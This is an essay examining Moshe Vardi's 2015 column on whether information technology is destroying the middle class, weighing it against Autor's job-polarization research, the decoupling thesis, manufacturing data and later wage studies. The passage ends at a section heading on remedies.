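# Moshe Vardi's "Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?" and the debate on automation and inequality

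## Vardi's February 2015 column and how he came to write it

*Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?* is a one-page column by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, published in the February 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Vardi argued that computers were shrinking the middle class by eliminating middle-wage office and factory jobs. His long-run bet was on "disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment".

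The debate Vardi joined is about two centuries old. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines because they feared for their livelihoods. Economists have mostly replied that this fear rests on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment." The phrase now means lasting joblessness when machines replace workers faster than new work appears, but Keynes expected the problem to be temporary. In 1964, President Johnson appointed a national commission on automation, which found no threat to employment at the time but recommended a guaranteed minimum income as insurance. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, recounts this history in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the paper Vardi responds to in his column.

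### From offshoring to robots

Vardi is a logician by training who made his name in automated reasoning, the use of computers to carry out and check logical deductions. He teaches at Rice University in Houston and edited Communications of the ACM from 2008 to 2017. He came to the subject of jobs through offshoring. Around 2004, after the dot-com crash, computer scientists feared that companies would move programming work abroad, and Vardi co-sponsored a study of this for the ACM. The report came out in 2006. In the Communications interview *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, Vardi recalls that the society's chief executive then persuaded him to run the magazine. He also recalls that when he began lecturing on automation and its harm to workers, someone came up to him afterwards and told him to stop because such talks would be bad for funding.

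In the slides for a later talk, *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work*, Vardi begins the story in 2011, when IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat the two greatest champions of the American television quiz Jeopardy! by a wide margin. He titled the next slide *Race Against the Machine*, after a book from the same year in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that digital technology was speeding up innovation and leaving many kinds of workers behind.

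Vardi cited the book in October 2012, in an essay for The Atlantic, *The Consequences Of Machine Intelligence* (2012). Commentators had blamed the Great Recession for the loss of millions of jobs, and he thought that productivity growth from technology was at least a major factor too. By 2045, he wrote, machines would be able to do, if not everything, then "a very significant fraction of the work that humans can do". He gave no calculation for the year, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had also picked for the "singularity", a runaway explosion of machine intelligence. Vardi had just described Kurzweil's followers as not quite in the mainstream. He extrapolated instead from fifty years of steady progress in AI, which suggested to him that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had been right to predict, decades earlier, that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

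Vardi spent much of the rest of the essay replying to people who had told him not to worry. Some had pointed out that technology has destroyed jobs since the Industrial Revolution and that new ones have always appeared. He answered that nineteenth-century machines competed with human muscle, whereas "now machines are competing with human brain". Others had promised a life of leisure. Vardi did not want one because he considered work essential to human well-being, and he added that the economic system would need radical restructuring before billions of people could live without jobs.

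The philosopher Samir Chopra (2012) replied the same month, in *If machines do all the work what will humans do*, that this last point was the one to worry about. He thought leisure is dreary only for people who picture it as sitcoms and potato chips. He worried instead about who gets the income, and expected the future economy to look much like today's, with wealth concentrated in a few hands.

Vardi may or may not have read the reply, but his own emphasis moved in that direction. In a January 2013 interview for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he told Steven Cherry (2013) that economists had started to notice some thirty years of squeezed incomes for middle- and low-income workers, with a growing portion of the economy going to capital. He judged how endangered a job was by asking how "routinized" it is. By this test, toll collectors and checkout clerks were in danger, and people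 who sell things by cold-calling strangers were less so, because he thought robots were very far from the human contact that such work requires. He also complained that labor economists were having this discussion mostly by themselves, and said that the people who build the technology ought to take part.

Six months later he gave the discussion space in his own magazine. In his July 2013 editorial, "The Great Robotics Debate", he asked whether automation destroys more jobs than it creates, and he introduced an article by the writer Martin Ford. The article's main point, Ford (2013) wrote in *Could Robots and Automation cause an Unemployment Crisis*, was that most of the work an economy needs is on some level routine and predictable. Ford included skilled and white-collar work, so he doubted that acquiring more skills would protect anybody.

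### What Autor told the central bankers

Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City gathers most of the world's central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In 2014 the speakers included Janet Yellen of the Federal Reserve, Mario Draghi of the European Central Bank, and Autor, who presented his paper on Friday, August 22. His draft for the meeting, which has the same title as the published version, was under embargo until 9:30 that morning.

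Autor starts from the fact that in conventional programming, somebody must understand every step of a task before writing the steps down. He calls a task *routine*, whether or not it is boring, if it follows rules explicit enough to program this way, as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly do. This definition is much narrower than Ford's "routine and predictable", since a job can be predictable without anyone being able to state its rules.

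Two other kinds of work have been hard to automate. *Abstract tasks* require problem-solving, judgment or persuasion, and are typical of professional, technical and managerial jobs. *Manual tasks*, such as those in cleaning and home care, require physical adaptability or dealing with people in person. Both are hard to automate for the same reason, which Autor calls *Polanyi's paradox* after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognize a bird from a glimpse, but they cannot state the rules they follow, so a programmer cannot write those rules into code.

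Autor predicts from this that, as computing gets cheaper, the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs should grow while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks. This is because routine tasks are common in middle-paid jobs, while abstract tasks belong mostly to high-paid jobs and manual tasks to low-paid ones. The pattern is called *job polarization*, a term that the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning introduced in 2003. It describes jobs, whereas the *middle class* consists of households with incomes around the median. A bookkeeper married to a surgeon, for example, has a middle-paid job but a rich household.

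Autor also argued to the bankers that when machines take over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks usually become more valuable, an effect economists call complementarity. A construction worker with a front-end loader does far more work in a day than one with a shovel, and the loader needs someone to operate it. But a worker who can use only a shovel will generally see his wages fall.

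Much of the press found Autor reassuring. Financial Advisor reported that robots and computers take fewer jobs than some believe. The American Conservative took his advice to be "fear not". In a summary of the New York Times's coverage, MIT News credited him with the claim that robots will not replace humans in the labor market, which is more categorical than anything in his paper. Jon Hilsenrath of The Wall Street Journal instead focused on the sales, office and factory workers whose wage gains automation had weakened, in an article that ForexLive (2014) summarized two days after the talk.

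### The argument of the column

Vardi thought the relief premature. He quoted one of the headlines, which told everybody to relax, and set against it what he called a careful reading of the paper. Put in order, his argument in Communications of the ACM goes like this:

1. Autor holds that journalists and experts overstate how far machines replace human workers.
2. Polanyi's paradox is a real barrier, so major displacement of workers is unlikely in the near term, "say, the next 10 years".
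3. Computer scientists are trying to get around the barrier with machines that learn from human examples, so it is risky to bet against major advances in the next 50 years.
4. Automation is doing harm already, because it polarizes the job market and destroys routine office and manufacturing jobs.
5. Polarization results in a shrinking middle class and in growing disparity of income and wealth.
6. Autor expects the economy and the workforce to adjust in the long run. But AI's progress over the past 50 years has been dramatic, the next 50 will probably be as impressive, and Vardi therefore bets on disruption.

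Vardi took his account of the present job market from Autor, along with the observation that machine learning might get around Polanyi's paradox, but the dates are his own. Autor did not estimate how long the paradox would hold, and he described its future as a subject of active debate among computer scientists. Some of them expected learning machines to match or exceed human abilities as computing power and data grew. Others suspected that the machines would only ever be right on average and would miss the most important exceptions. Vardi, a computer scientist himself, claimed only that it would be imprudent to rely on the second group being right, which is a weaker claim, and easier to defend, than saying the first group was right.

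In his opening quotation from Autor, Vardi includes the claim that commentators "overstate the extent of machine substitution for human labor" but omits the words that follow in the paper, "and ignore the strong complementarities". Later in the column, he does report that machines complement professionals and managers and make their services more valuable. Autor also thinks these workers get most of the benefit, and he sees little of it for waiters or cleaners. Still, someone who read only the column would conclude that Autor is optimistic because machines are clumsy, and would expect his optimism to end once they no longer are.

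Vardi and Autor could agree that machines will overcome Polanyi's paradox and still disagree just as much about what follows. In his conclusions, Autor supposes that the breakthroughs arrive soon, in both abstract and manual work, and asks what would then happen to the demand for labor. He answers from history. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and the farmers of 1900 could hardly have foreseen how many people would one day work in health care, finance or entertainment. Vardi's column contains almost no argument on this question. Fast progress in AI is a reason to expect more capable machines, but it is not enough reason to expect that new work will fail to appear. Vardi had given such a reason in The Atlantic, where he wrote that machines now compete with brains as well as muscle and that people may find themselves outcompeted altogether. He left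 this premise out of the column, although its final bet depends on it.

The step from jobs to the middle class is also Vardi's own. Autor's paper studies how many people work in different occupations and what they earn, and it contains no data on household incomes or wealth. Autor was careful even about wages. In a footnote on critics of the polarization research, he leaves readers to judge whether shifts between occupations help to explain wage inequality, while Vardi calls growing disparity the "immediate outcome" of polarization. Autor had himself connected technology to the middle class in "How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class", a 2013 New York Times piece with the economist David Dorn, but his Jackson Hole paper does not establish the link.

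Vardi also left out Autor's forecast that polarization "will not continue indefinitely", which would have complicated the column's ending. Many middle-paid jobs, such as radiology technician and electrician, combine routine technical tasks with work that requires flexibility and human contact. Autor conjectured that employers could not separate the two without a substantial drop in quality. Vardi reduced this to the remark that Autor is a long-term optimist.

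In the column, Vardi uses only Autor's paper as evidence, apart from a passing mention of government job projections. He doesn't name Brynjolfsson and McAfee, or Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, the Oxford researchers whose well-known 2013 paper estimated that 47 percent of American workers held jobs at high risk of automation. He does mention Brynjolfsson and McAfee in his Atlantic essay and his talks. The 47 percent estimate appears in a later account of his work by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

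In his February 2015 column, Vardi was more cautious about timing than he had been in The Atlantic, asking readers only not to bet against major advances before about 2065. A year later he was less cautious, and expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years, according to *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016).

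## Job polarization: what Vardi took from David Autor

Vardi took his account of job polarization from Autor, and it builds on a model that Autor published in 2003 with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Under the standard theory at the time, computers raised the demand for skilled workers, which made it hard to explain why jobs in cleaning and food service should grow. Autor, Levy and Murnane asked instead which tasks a computer can do.

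### How cheaper computing changes jobs and wages

The process starts with the falling price of computing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that the real cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, mostly after 1980. Employers therefore have a growing reason to buy software instead of paying clerks to sort, copy and add up.

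Autor argues that the effect on everybody else depends on whether computers help with the tasks that remain, whether customers buy more as output grows, and how quickly newcomers can enter the occupation. Professionals do well on all three counts. A doctor or lawyer who can find records in seconds has more time to interpret them. Demand for their work seems to have kept up with supply; for example, spending on medicine has risen as a share of the economy as doctors have become able to treat more. Newcomers arrive slowly because training takes five to ten years.

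Waiters and cleaners are in a much weaker position. Computers barely change how many tables a waiter can serve. People buy more of these services as they get richer, but not much more when prices fall. Almost anyone can take such a job at short notice, including clerks who have just lost theirs. Autor therefore expects employment to grow at both ends of the pay scale, but wages to grow mainly at the top unless labor is scarce.

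In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 20 are lawyers, 50 are clerks and 30 are cleaners. Filing software becomes cheap, and employers cut 20 of the clerks' jobs. The lawyers can now handle more cases, and clients want them to, but only five of the former clerks qualify as lawyers. The other 15 become cleaners.

| Occupation | Workers before | Workers after | Hourly wage before | Hourly wage after |
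|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 20 | 25 | $60 | $70 |
| Clerks | 50 | 30 | $25 | $24 |
| Cleaners | 30 | 45 | $12 | $11 |

Nobody in the town is unemployed, and the average wage rises from $28.10 to $29.65. But the median worker, who is a clerk both before and after, earns a dollar less. The richer lawyers want more cleaning. That alone would have raised the cleaners' wage to $13, but the 15 newcomers push it down to $11. If those 15 had retired instead, wages would have polarized along with employment.

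### The evidence in Autor's paper

Autor sorted all American jobs outside farming into ten groups, using census data from 1979 to 2012. Four of the groups make up the middle: sales, office work, production, and machine operators and laborers. They accounted for 60 percent of employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Managers, professionals and technicians gained share, and so did service workers such as cleaners, cooks and care aides, whose share had been flat from 1959 to 1979. The same groups tended to gain or lose in each period. The changes in 1999–2007 and in the recession years that followed had a correlation of 0.80, so the recession mostly continued a shift already under way.

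Vardi wrote that information technology was destroying "wide swaths" of routine jobs. Autor's figures are less dramatic: the number of people in the middle groups rose in almost every period up to 2007, though more slowly than total employment. These groups then shrank by 5 to 15 percent between 2007 and 2012. A falling share of employment is not evidence that jobs have disappeared, although many people can be laid off even while the total number of jobs grows.

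For Europe, Autor used a study by Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons, who compared 16 countries between 1993 and 2010. The middle-paid share of employment fell in all of them, by between 4.9 percentage points (Portugal) and 14.9 (Ireland). The high-paid share rose in all 16, but the low-paid share rose in only 14. Vardi wrote in his column that both shares rose in all 16. The error is small, but critics have disputed the growth in low-paid work more than any other part of the pattern.

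Autor thought that so many countries were unlikely to have changed in the same direction without a common cause, but that they differed too much for it to be the only one. In a 2010 report for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, he named the automation of routine work as a key contributor to polarization, and trade and offshoring as smaller ones. In his 2014 paper, he added weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and changes in tax policy to the causes of the wider employment and wage trends, and warned that the effect of any one cause is hard to isolate. Of all these causes, Vardi's column discusses only technology.

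Wages moved differently from employment. Vardi reports that they rose steadily for managers, professionals and technicians between 1979 and 2007. They rose more slowly in the four middle groups, and in two of these they fell after 2000. Low-paid service workers did somewhat better than the middle in the 1980s and 1990s, but their wages generally fell from 1999 to 2007, even though their jobs were multiplying faster than any others. Vardi repeats as a finding what Autor called a "strong hunch", that people who had lost middle-paid jobs, or could no longer find a first one, were crowding into service work, like the 15 clerks in the invented town.

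### What Vardi left out

The column also omits a puzzle that Autor discusses for several pages. After 2000, high-skill jobs no longer grew as the theory predicts they should. Autor ranked occupations by their 1979 pay and found that the top fifth gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007. Between 1999 and 2012, the fraction of college graduates in professional, technical and managerial work fell by more than a percentage point, while the fraction in manual service jobs rose by 1.5 points.

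In the 1980s, the occupations losing share of employment reached up to about the 45th percentile of the pay ranking, and after 1999 they reached past the 75th. Vardi could have used this for his own argument, since it might suggest that computers were taking over more skilled work. Autor considered this explanation but doubted it, because business investment in computers and software had fallen from almost 5 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.5 percent in early 2014. If firms had found new ways to automate well-paid work, he would have expected them to invest more. He suspected that the bursting of the dot-com bubble had depressed both investment and the demand for skilled workers. He also blamed the financial crisis and competition from Chinese imports for the weak job market of the 2000s as a whole.

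Spending is a rough measure of automation, since a dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 2000. Still, the drop weakens Vardi's claim that information technology caused the damage up to the time he wrote. It weakens his account of the 1980s and 1990s less, because investment was rising then, and it doesn't affect his forecast about the next 50 years.

Autor expects many middle-skill jobs to last, and this matters more for Vardi's forecast. Some of these jobs are even taking on tasks from higher-skill ones. Nurse practitioners, for example, now diagnose and prescribe in place of doctors. If Autor is right, middle-skill work will shrink only so far, and Vardi could not simply extend the trend.

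### Did American employment polarize at all?

Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt disputed the theory in 2013, before Autor's talk and Vardi's column. By their count, low-wage service jobs did not begin to gain a larger share of employment until the 2000s. According to *Timing matters*, an Economic Policy Institute post by one of the three, the full pattern of growth at both ends of the wage scale did not occur in that decade either, and changes in the mix of occupations were clearly not driving wages.

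In reply, Autor granted in his footnotes that nobody can count occupations consistently over several decades, because the Census Bureau keeps redefining them, but he thought the critics' corrections had produced anomalous results. He added that workers without a college degree had plainly moved out of routine jobs and into service jobs. He conceded more on wages. He and David Dorn had compared local labor markets and found that job polarization contributed to wage polarization from 1980 to 2005. But after 2000 low-wage service jobs grew faster while their pay fell, so the connection was "clearly not immutable".

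Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn took the timing objection further in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019). The Census Bureau's 2000 revision of its occupation codes made low-paid occupations suddenly look larger. The government's monthly household survey had classified workers under both the old and new codes for 2000 to 2002, so Hunt and Nunn could measure the jump and remove it. After this correction, low-paid occupations gained share only from 2002 to 2012, long after computers had begun to spread and wage inequality had begun to rise.

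They also grouped workers by individual hourly wage instead of occupation. They divided the workers of 1979 into four equal groups, adjusted the boundaries only for inflation, and measured each group's share of workers every year. By 2018 the top group, above $25.25 an hour in 2018 dollars, had grown from 25 to 35 percent of workers. The bottom group, at $11.71 or less, had shrunk from 25 to 18 percent. The middle shrank mainly because people moved up. Women moved into higher groups for most of the period, while men moved into lower ones in the 1980s and only partly recovered.

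But workers in 2018 were older and better educated than in 1979. Hunt and Nunn estimate that without this change, the bottom group would have grown considerably and the upper two groups would have shrunk, which would have been a general shift downward rather than polarization.

Defenders of the polarization thesis have two reasonable answers. First, polarization need only mean that the middle does worse than both ends, so the low-paid share does not have to rise. Second, Autor noted in 2019 that workers without degrees do polarize when considered separately. Hunt and Nunn concede this and accept that rising education may be hiding polarization in the workforce as a whole.

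They have a stronger case against using occupations to explain inequality, as Vardi does when he argues that polarization leads to growing disparity. They calculate that 86 percent of the increase in wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within occupations, as pay gaps widened among lawyers, for example. Changes in the number of lawyers and clerks cannot account for that.

*Did Technology Wreck the American Middle Class?* (Work in Progress, 2013), a sociologist's reply to a newspaper essay by Autor and Dorn, raised a further difficulty. He sorted 840 occupations by skill and autonomy and found that the low-skill share of jobs fell by 15 percent between 1960 and 2005, while other researchers were finding growth in low-wage jobs. He argued that some low-skill work must once have paid decently because large manufacturers modeled their wages on union contracts, a practice they later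 dropped. He accepted that technology had played an important part. But if he is right, a machine operator's job can stop paying a middle-class wage even if no machine replaces the operator.

Autor no longer treats polarization as a complete explanation. His later review, whose title ends in "Vast Uncertainty", is described in Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*. It presents polarization as one of four frameworks for relating technology to inequality.

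### Polarization since the column

Job polarization has since ended. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) divided American occupations into three tiers by average pay. They found strong polarization from 2000 to 2010 and much weaker polarization from 2010 to 2016, so the trend had already begun to fade when Vardi described it. Between 2016 and 2022, the low and middle tiers each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, and the high tier gained slightly more than 4.

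Autor had predicted that polarization would end because middle-skill jobs would hold up. But the biggest change was at the low end, where service jobs stopped gaining share in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues attribute this mainly to rising pay for low-wage work in a tighter labor market. Their explanation fits Vardi's reasoning rather well. In a June 2016 talk covered by Communications of the ACM, he argued that a machine able to clear restaurant tables would be very expensive, so nobody would buy one to replace a minimum-wage busboy. By the same logic, higher wages make the machine more attractive. Deming and colleagues suggest self-service checkouts as a possible example.

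Vardi was right about routine office work. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8 percent of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. Retail sales, another middle-paid field, lost 850,000 jobs between 2013 and 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million. The recent growth in high-paid jobs does not show that the people who lost office and retail jobs moved up, because employment shares do not track individuals. A new graduate may take the new management job while the former secretary retires early. Vardi said in the same 2016 talk that he expected automated cars to put drivers out of work, and he thought those drivers were more likely to move down than up.

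### From middle-paid jobs to the middle class

The same job loss can affect two households very differently. In the invented town, if two clerks married to each other both become cleaners, their combined wage falls from $50 an hour to $22. If a clerk married to a lawyer becomes a cleaner, the couple's combined wage falls only from $85 to $81. The effect of polarization on the middle class therefore depends on who lives together and how many of them work.

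The American middle class shrank from 61 percent of the population in 1971 to 51 percent in 2023, according to the Pew Research Center (2024). Pew counts a household as middle-income if its income, adjusted for household size, is between two-thirds and double the national median. The upper-income share rose from 11 to 19 percent, more than the lower-income share, which rose from 27 to 30 percent.

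Pew's boundaries rise with the median, so a family can get richer and still fall out of the middle. *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, adjusts its boundaries only for the cost of living. According to its follow-up, *The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper Middle Class*, the core middle class fell from 36 percent of families in 1979 to 31 percent in 2024, and the share of families below it also fell. CBS News reported that the upper middle class, which starts at about $154,000 a year for a family of four, is now the largest group.

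AEI's measure is better for judging whether families can afford more than they used to, and Pew's is better for judging whether some are falling behind the rest. Neither shows the middle class shrinking mainly into lower income groups, so "destroying" is the wrong word for what had happened to it by 2015 or has happened since.

The timing also fits Vardi's argument poorly. In a Pew Research Center table based on census data, the middle-income share of adults fell from 59 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 2010. It was still 52 percent in 2024, although middle-paid jobs had continued to decline as a share of employment.

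## Stagnant wages: Brynjolfsson and McAfee's decoupling and the dispute over its cause

A household can stay in the middle of the income distribution for thirty years and still be disappointed if middle incomes stop growing. Vardi mentioned this stagnation only briefly in his column, but it became central to his talks and essays over the next two years. He took the evidence from Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who call the pattern the *great decoupling*.

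Brynjolfsson and McAfee track four American statistics: labor productivity (output per hour of work), GDP, the number of private-sector jobs, and median household income. All four rose together for more than three decades after the Second World War. *The Great Decoupling of the US Economy* (McAfee 2012) described two later divergences. In the early 1980s, median household income began to grow more slowly than the other three, although the economy still created plenty of jobs, many of them badly paid. After 2001, job growth also fell behind productivity and GDP. By the end of 2011, median household income was lower than at any point since 1996.

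McAfee accepted that tax policy, globalization and offshoring were powerful causes, but he thought technology was a cause too. Computers took over routine work first, which pushed down the median wage. As machines get cheaper and more capable, employers increasingly prefer buying them to hiring people, which holds back both jobs and pay. He therefore did not expect the four lines to converge again soon.

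### When pay and jobs fell behind

Vardi used McAfee's charts in a talk at Oxford in December 2015. In the article he adapted from the talk, published in May 2016, he describes a single break in the 1980s, after which both private employment and median household income "have flattened". According to Communications of the ACM, he told a New York audience in June 2016 that productivity and GDP had kept growing from about 1980 while jobs and wages had not.

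He was wrong about jobs. American private employers had about 74 million people on their payrolls in 1980 and about 111 million in 2000, an increase of half, while the adult population grew by about a quarter. The labor economist Susan Houseman recalls in *The Role of Manufacturing in a Jobs Recovery* (2014) that people called the economy of the 1990s the American jobs machine, and that employment growth slowed abruptly only after 2000. Vardi's article reproduces the first and last of the three charts in McAfee's post but omits the middle one, which covers the two decades when incomes lagged and jobs did not.

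Brynjolfsson and McAfee have not always given the same dates either. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* describes a chart that Brynjolfsson liked to show, in which productivity and employment separate in 2000. In the abstract of a February 2014 talk, *The Great Decoupling*, Brynjolfsson wrote that wages and employment had both decoupled from productivity in the past 15 years. By June 2015, when Bernstein and Raman (2015) interviewed him and McAfee for Harvard Business Review in *The Great Decoupling*, he was again describing two separate breaks. None of these versions has job growth stalling in 1980.

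Vardi's date has some support from the Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines*, which redrew the pair's chart using total factor productivity, a measure of output relative to labor and capital combined. On that measure, the decoupling took place around 1980. But changing the productivity measure does not change the fact that 37 million jobs were added.

Employment boomed for twenty years as computers spread, and job growth slowed only around the time that Chinese imports surged. Computers would be a more obvious explanation if jobs and pay had both stalled just as the personal computer arrived.

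Timing is also a problem for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's explanation. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that by the mid-2000s productivity growth had fallen back to its pre-1996 pace and stayed relatively low. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast in those years, output per hour should have risen unusually fast. He answered that GDP leaves out free goods such as Wikipedia, and that new technology can take decades to show up in the statistics, as electricity did. The delay is plausible, but a technology that has not yet changed how firms produce things can hardly have put many people out of work.

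### How large the pay gap is

In *Will robots take our jobs?*, an April 2016 essay for The Conversation, Vardi wrote that wages for private nonsupervisory employees had stagnated since the late 1960s and that wages had been falling as a share of GDP since 1970. That November he wrote that, after adjusting for inflation, production workers earned no more than in 1968.

Comparisons over such long periods are very sensitive to the measure of inflation. If one price index rises half a percentage point less per year than another, a wage that looks flat over 48 years by the faster-rising index has grown by 27 percent by the slower-rising one. Wages also leave out benefits such as employers' contributions to health insurance, which have become a larger part of the cost of employing someone.

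Comparing pay with productivity can also mislead. Suppose output per worker at a factory rises by 50 percent, the price of its product stays the same, and the owner raises pay by 50 percent. The workers still get the same share of the revenue. But if consumer prices have risen by 20 percent, their real pay is up only 25 percent, and a chart of real pay against productivity shows a wide gap. A reader of Vardi's Oxford article raised this kind of objection in the comments and linked to a Heritage Foundation paper on productivity and compensation.

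The objection is only partly right. Econbrowser's *Compensation, Productivity and Labor Share* adjusts pay by the price of output instead, and the gap that remains is the fall in labor's share of income. That share fell about eight times as fast after 2000 as between 1967 and 2000. So before 2000, workers as a group roughly kept their share, and the typical worker fell behind mostly because other workers' pay grew faster. After 2000, owners of capital gained at the expense of workers in general.

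Economists disagree about what caused that later shift. McAfee cited a study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labor's share had fallen in 42 of 59 countries. They concluded that information technology had made equipment cheaper, so firms bought more of it. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin studied the American decline in 2013 and considered offshoring a leading explanation.

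### The evidence from factories

Vardi's favorite evidence for automation came from manufacturing. American factories were producing more than ever, he told the New York audience, yet they employed about as many people as in 1947. Their workers' productivity had doubled in twenty years, so they needed about half as many workers for the same output.

Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found that the strong growth in manufacturing output came largely from computers and electronics. The industry makes up about 13 percent of manufacturing by value, but government statisticians adjust its output for quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for this year's faster model, 100 of the new computers count as 115 of the old. Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct, but it means that measured output can rise sharply while factories make fewer machines.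 Between 1977 and 2016, measured output rose by 19,257 percent in the computer industry and by 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing.

| Houseman's measure | With computers | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output growth as a percentage of private-sector growth, 1979–2000 | 97 | 45 |
| The same, 2000–2016 | 63 | 12 |
| Percentage of manufacturing's lag in job growth that higher productivity accounts for, 1977–2016 | 85 | 39 |

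Without computers, manufacturing output was more than 6 percent lower in 2016 than in 2007, which is no record.

Productivity can also rise without any new machines. Houseman describes a large American furniture plant that imported all its wooden furniture from China and had its upholstery fabric cut and sewn there. When a company sends its most labor-intensive work abroad, output per remaining worker rises, and the statistics look the same as if it had bought robots.

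Factory employment peaked at over 19 million in 1979, fell by 7 percent in the 1980s, changed little in the 1990s, and then dropped by 20 percent between 2000 and 2007. Gradual automation might be expected to produce a steadier decline. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from China caused about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment. Houseman reviewed the research up to 2018 and found that trade had contributed significantly to the collapse of the 2000s and that there was little evidence that automation had caused it.

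Vardi answered the trade explanation in the Oxford article by arguing that China had been losing factory jobs too, so it could not simply have taken America's. His chart of China covers 1990 to 2008. But Houseman cites a US International Trade Commission analysis that found Chinese manufacturing employment grew significantly between 1998 and 2014.

Automation may still have done harm. Houseman warns that such accounting cannot establish causes, and competition from imports may push companies to automate. But Vardi could not infer from high output and low employment that robots had taken the jobs.

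The jobs have not really come back since. Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, notes that the official count of factory employment has been rising, while a series from the payroll company ADP is essentially flat. Even the official figures show very little recovery among production and nonsupervisory workers, whose wages Vardi was writing about.

### What economists blame

Vardi was more careful when he addressed the cause directly. In the Conversation essay, he asked whether automation was the main reason for the economic decline of working Americans, and answered that it is "easier to agree on the data than to agree on causality". He named globalization, deregulation and the decline of unions as other possible factors. He then cited a poll and a study by International Monetary Fund staff as evidence that technology mattered.

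The Initiative on Global Markets (2014), at the University of Chicago, asked a panel of leading academic economists whether information technology and automation were "a central reason" for a decade of stagnant median wages. Vardi reported that 43 percent of those polled agreed and 28 percent disagreed. Those figures give more weight to more confident economists. In the Kent Clark Center's *Robots*, 15 of the 45 panel members agreed, 9 disagreed, 13 were uncertain, and the rest had no opinion or did not answer. Autor agreed, but added that trade was probably as important and that he would include the decline of unions. Angus Deaton strongly disagreed. Vardi had just cited Deaton's work with Anne Case, on rising deaths among middle-aged white Americans, as the most shocking sign of the decline he was trying to explain.

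He also left out the panel's other question, on which 34 of the 45 agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment and one disagreed. The Washington Examiner's *Economists* reported both answers and concluded that robots were not taking jobs but were probably lowering wages. This is a fair reading of the poll, and it is more favorable to Autor's position than to Vardi's.

In the IMF study *Causes and Consequences of Income Inequality*, Dabla-Norris, Kochhar and colleagues (2015) examined almost 100 countries from 1980 to 2012. They measured technology by the share of computing and communications equipment in each country's capital stock. They found that inequality rose as this share grew and as labor-market institutions such as unions weakened, while globalization played a smaller part. They cite an OECD estimate that technology accounts for nearly a third of the widening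 gap between high and low earners in rich countries. Vardi summarized the study accurately, but it concerns inequality, which can grow even while the median wage is rising. Dabla-Norris and colleagues also say that causality is hard to establish with full confidence.

Better evidence for Vardi came in 2022 with "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality", in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared the pay of many groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. Their estimate covers differences between groups, so it is less useful for explaining why pay also diverged among similar workers.

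Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, gives schools a larger role. Computers raised the demand for educated workers, and the supply did not keep up. Average schooling rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 among those born from 1951 to 1993. Graduates became relatively scarce, and their pay rose relative to other workers' pay. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. His percentages cannot be added to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because when a machine replaces a worker without a degree, the resulting wage gap counts toward both.

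Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer reject technology as an explanation. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they blame policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers, such as those that weakened unions and let the federal minimum wage erode. Brynjolfsson had answered this sort of argument in 2015 by pointing out that the middle class had also been hollowing out in Germany and Sweden, where people have very different ideas about how to treat workers. He suspected a common force. His reply counts against the claim that technology had little to do with the hollowing out. But Germany and Sweden had the same computers as the United States and inequality there did not reach American levels, so institutions probably matter a good deal too.

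Wage trends over the last decade are hard to explain by technology alone. Computers kept improving, but Katz finds that wage inequality has narrowed modestly since about 2015 and that the pay advantage of college graduates has stopped growing. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew studied the labor shortage that followed the pandemic in "The Unexpected Compression" (2023). Employers had to compete for low-paid workers, and the resulting raises undid roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay. Vardi's claim in 2016 that real wages had been stagnant for 40 years was already too sweeping, and it does not fit the years since.

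### Remedies, globalization and the 2017 summit

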